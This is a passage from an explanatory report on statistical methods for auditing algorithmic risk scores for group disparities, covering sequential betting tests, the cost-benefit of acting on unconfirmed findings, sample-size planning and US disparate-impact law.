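where the outcome is 1 if the model gives the person a higher-risk score and 0 otherwise, and λ is the share of her money she stakes. With λ = 0.4, her money grows by 40% if only A's person gets the bad score, shrinks by 40% if only B's does, and otherwise stays the same. If the model treats the groups equally, the bet is fair and she can't expect to gain. A theorem about fair bets guarantees that the chance of her money *ever* reaching £20 is at most 5%. If it does, she can stop and declare a disparity. Her money is an e-value, the fair-bet measure of evidence described earlier.

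The auditor's choice of λ can't affect this guarantee as long as she sets it before seeing the next pair, but it determines how fast she wins. The method adjusts λ from past results and can make it negative to bet in the opposite direction. At the false positive rates in ProPublica's data, 45% and 23%, an auditor who staked the ideal share from the start would typically reach £20 after about 56 pairs of people who did not reoffend, while one who has to learn the share would take longer. The waiting time grows a little faster than the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap makes her wait more than four times as long.

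To allow for a tolerance, she subtracts it from the difference in each round. She splits her money between two games, one for each direction of the difference, and declares a violation if either half grows to 40 times its starting value. Detecting a violation takes longer when the true gap is closer to the tolerance.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with two ways of repeating an ordinary test, using data on credit defaults, income and health insurance. Repeated testing without a correction sometimes detected unfair models sooner than betting, but only when its false positive rate was above about 50%. Halving alpha at each new test reduced false positives, but detection was then slower than betting in almost every case. Betting also kept its guarantee when the population or the model changed during the audit, or when the auditor sampled some regions more heavily than others and knew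 by how much. If the auditor's money never reaches £20, she has not certified the model as fair, because the gap may just be small.

### What a confirmed disparity leaves open

A confirmed disparity is a gap of at least a certain size, on one metric, in the population the test records came from. For the COMPAS flags, that population is one Florida county.

Confirming a gap doesn't identify its cause. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. In their test data, the university admitted 32% of women and 48% of men, a gap that would remain significant after any correction. When they compared only applicants to the same department, the overall difference was no longer significant (p = 0.80). The one department with a significant gap favoured women, admitting 85% of women and 63% of men. FairTest lets developers check such explanations by naming an attribute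 that might account for a gap.

An attribute that explains a gap doesn't necessarily justify it. Tramèr and colleagues built a model that predicts how often patients will go to hospital, and found that its errors grew with patients' age. Most of this link disappeared among patients whose predictions the model was confident about. They suggest that an insurer could adjust premiums only for those patients, who make up about half of the total. But older patients still get worse predictions, and somebody has to decide whether low confidence is an acceptable reason. FairTest also assumes that its users are honest, so a developer who wanted a clean report could keep adding explanatory attributes until the gap vanished.

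Whether a gap is wrong can depend on how one expresses it. US hiring practice generally treats a group's selection rate as discriminatory if it is less than four-fifths of another group's. Among white Californians in the pricing example, 92% of lower earners and 96% of higher earners got the discount, a ratio of 0.96, which would easily meet that standard. But lower earners were also 1.8 times as likely to pay the high price. Both ratios describe the same data, and no test can determine which one to use.

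A smaller gap isn't always an improvement either because, as Ceross and Zhu point out, a company can narrow the gap in true positive rates by making the model worse for the group it serves better. They want auditors to report the gap along with each group's rates before and after the change.

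## What should be done about a fairness finding that has not been confirmed?

An auditor often has to decide what to do about a suspected disparity before anyone can test it on new records. Even a finding that is probably false can justify a follow-up study, a pause or a repair if that step is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent.

### What a 12% chance justifies

Take a finding with a 0.12 probability of being true, the figure calculated earlier for a long-shot hypothesis in a field with a lot of flexible analysis. Suppose that the disparity, if real, will do 20 units of harm over the next year, and that a check on fresh records costs 1 unit. On average the check averts 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 units of harm, so it is worth making. It would be worth making at any probability above 1/20, or 5%. (This assumes that the check never misses a real disparity. If it misses one in five,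 the break-even point rises to about 6%.)

A public accusation of discrimination has a much worse expected result. Suppose a true accusation would end the harm, a gain of 20 units, and a false one would do 10 units of damage to the company and to the credibility of later audits. The expected result is 0.12 × 20 − 0.88 × 10 = −6.4, and about seven in eight such accusations would be false. If a planned check then finds the disparity again, the probability that it is real rises to 0.68, as in the earlier replication example, and the accusation becomes worth making.

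The table adds two other steps. Pausing the model for the three months the check takes costs 2 units and prevents a quarter of the year's harm. A repair costs 4 units.

| Step | Gain if the disparity is real | Gain if it is not | Expected gain at 12% | Expected gain at 68% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on fresh records | 19 | −1 | 1.4 | 12.6 |
| Pause for three months | 3 | −2 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| Repair costing 4 | 16 | −4 | −1.6 | 9.6 |
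| Public accusation | 20 | −10 | −6.4 | 10.4 |

At 12%, only the check is worthwhile. But if a repair cost less than about 1.7 units, it would be better to make it immediately, without a check. If the harm were 100 units instead of 20, the pause would also be worthwhile, since it would avert 3 units of harm on average. The harm could easily be that large when a wrong score keeps someone in jail, because nobody can give the time back.

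The units are invented, and in a real case people will disagree about them. A company will tend to put a low figure on harm to strangers and a high one on harm to its reputation. Writing the figures down at least shows people what they disagree about, which may not be the statistics.

### Who pays for each mistake

A false alarm loses the developer money and damages its reputation. It can also hurt other people, such as job applicants whose good results an employer throws out because the test looked biased. A false assurance harms the group that the model treats badly, whose members may never find out. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, point out that people cannot challenge a practice they don't know exists. One of their cases is the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the US Federal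 Trade Commission, its facial recognition system wrongly matched shoppers to suspected shoplifters. Black, Latino, Asian and female shoppers were especially likely to be affected. The company settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology.

A company will loudly contest a false accusation, but a false assurance usually produces no complaint. Auditors who respond only to complaints will therefore tend to become too cautious about raising alarms.

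Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the null hypothesis of an audit to a legal presumption, because whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. Limited data therefore favour the developer if the audit presumes that the model is fair, and count against the developer if it presumes that the model is unfair. An auditor has to choose between these presumptions before calculating anything.

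### Acting early or waiting

The strongest reason to act early is that some groups will never be large enough for a quick confirmation, so if auditors always wait for one, the smallest groups get the least protection. Waiting also rewards companies for withholding records, which is often the only reason outsiders' evidence is weak. Acting early is in the employer's interest too. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis by employment lawyers, advises companies to look for disparities regularly, because a company that finds one early can investigate it and consider alternatives before anyone sues.

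The main argument for waiting is that correcting a false finding can create a real disparity. Suppose a risk score's false positive rate is really 30% in every group, but one small group shows 45% in the developer's records by chance. If the developer raises that group's threshold until its rate in those records is 30%, its rate among new defendants will be roughly 20%, while other groups' rates stay at 30%. The score will also miss more of the people in that group who do reoffend.

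Acting too early on a suspected unfairness can also break the law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had outperformed others, because it feared a discrimination suit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself discrimination, because the department lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose such a suit. A 12% finding would fall far short of that standard.

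I find the case for waiting for confirmation persuasive when the next step is an accusation or a repair that treats groups differently. It is much weaker when the next step is collecting more records, correcting faulty data or having a person review doubtful decisions, since these do little harm if the disparity turns out to be a fluke.

### How many people an audit needs

An audit that finds "no significant disparity" in a small group usually provides very little evidence that the model treats that group fairly. Suppose 15 of the 40 non-reoffenders in a group (37.5%) get a higher-risk score, compared with 30% overall. The gap is not significant (p ≈ 0.33), but its 95% interval runs from 7.5 points in the group's favour to 22.5 points against it, so the model may be treating the group much worse than average.

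A test on 40 such people misses a 15-point gap about half the time, so a null result should lower a 12% chance of such a gap only to about 6%. A larger check would then still be just about worth doing. A null result from a test with 80% power would lower the chance to about 3%.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning an adequate test. For an alpha of 0.05 and 80% power, the total number of people needed in two groups is

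n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × (σ₁ + σ₂) / (gap − tolerance))²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for that alpha and power, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the metric varies from person to person in each group. For a false positive rate,

σ² = rate × (1 − rate) / (share of the group that does not reoffend).

The division is there because people who reoffend tell us nothing about false positives, though the auditor has to sample them too.

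Suppose the auditor expects false positive rates of 30% and 45%, 40% of each group reoffends, and she tolerates no gap. Then

- σ₁ = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 0.60) ≈ 0.592
- σ₂ = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 0.60) ≈ 0.642
- n = (2.80 × 1.234 / 0.15)² ≈ 530

She needs about 265 people in each group. (The formula is slightly cautious. It uses the cut-off for a two-sided test, although Singh and colleagues test for a gap in one direction only. The one-sided cut-off of 1.645 would give about 420 in total.)

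Small changes in the question have large effects on the number of people the auditor needs. She needs about 600 in each group with a tolerance of 5 points, and about 575 with no tolerance but a correction for 48 comparisons. Singh and colleagues suggest that an auditor who wants to certify that the gap is under 5 points should swap the two hypotheses, so that the test has to reject unfairness. The same formula then requires about 2,200 people in each group when both groups truly have a rate of 30%. The number also depends on the metric. In an income-prediction example, an audit of true positive rates needed about 1.6 times as many people as one that compared only the share of each group with a positive prediction.

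An auditor who already has thousands of records for everyone else needs fewer from the small group, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from that group. She would need about 145 of its members to detect a 15-point gap and about 315 to detect a 10-point gap. If the group supplies only 40 non-reoffenders a year, she would wait about two years to detect the 15-point gap and almost five to detect the 10-point gap.

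### How US employment law weighs the numbers

The ban on job discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both intentional discrimination and *disparate impact*, in which a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. In a disparate impact lawsuit, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

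The four-fifths rule mentioned earlier comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treat a breach of the rule as evidence of adverse impact. However, a smaller difference can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may do the legal equivalent of a follow-up study by looking at a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere.

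The exceptions are necessary because the 80% ratio does not account for sample size. Suppose an employer considers 20 men and 20 women, each with a 50% chance of selection. The women's rate will fall below 80% of the men's about 23% of the time by chance. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, selection rates of 50% for men and 42% for women give a ratio of 84%, which meets the rule, but chance would produce a gap that wide only about three times in 10,000. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the groups did not differ. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* reports the same result and finds that the rule misses many real cases.

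The rule's future is in doubt. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions based on race, though it noted they were still in effect. Two weeks later, the government renewed the guidelines' record-keeping requirement until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). The EEOC has proposed withdrawing the guidelines and, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, has sent the proposal to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

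Disparate impact remains part of Title VII because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, and Constangy points out that only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove it. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact claims, so private plaintiffs now matter more. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can also support a claim of intentional discrimination.

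Chien and colleagues studied 15 civil enforcement actions over algorithms in employment, housing, insurance and other fields. They report that courts typically look at the four-fifths rule and tests of statistical significance, and generally require a disparity to be practically significant too. Plaintiffs must also link the disparity to the challenged practice. Much weaker evidence can justify an investigation. For example, customers' complaints that the Apple Card's lending algorithm discriminated against women did not prove the charge, but they justified an investigation by New York's financial regulator. The regulator compared applicants using regression analysis that allowed for legitimate credit factors, and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

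Several of the other actions ended in settlements, including one in which the tenant-screening company SafeRent agreed to pay $2.28 million and change its scoring. A settlement does not show whether the statistics would have persuaded a court. The list of 15 actions is also incomplete, because American agencies and courts keep separate and often patchy records, which would not include suspicions that nobody pursued.

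### Wording a finding and a null result

"The score discriminates against young women" claims too much for an exploratory finding, and "no conclusions can be drawn" claims too little, because the finding may well justify a check. An auditor who had searched 48 groups could write:

> We compared false positive rates in 48 groups of defendants. The widest gap was for women under 25. Of the 40 who did not reoffend, 19 (48%) had a higher-risk score, against 30% of all non-reoffenders. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 2 to 33 points. The true gap is probably smaller than we measured, because we picked the widest of the 48. Chance alone would produce one or two gaps this significant among that many comparisons. We have not tested the finding on other records, and it does not establish that the score treats young women unfairly. We recommend testing it on about 315 women under 25 from next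 year's records, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap.

For a null result, the auditor should give the interval and the size of gap that the audit could have missed:

> We planned one comparison, between women under 25 and all defendants. Of the 40 women under 25 who did not reoffend, 15 (38%) had a higher-risk score, compared with 30% overall. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% interval runs from 7.5 points below the overall rate to 22.5 points above it. An audit of this size would miss a 15-point gap about half the time. We found no clear evidence of a disparity, but we cannot rule one out. We will repeat the comparison when we have records for 315 women under 25.
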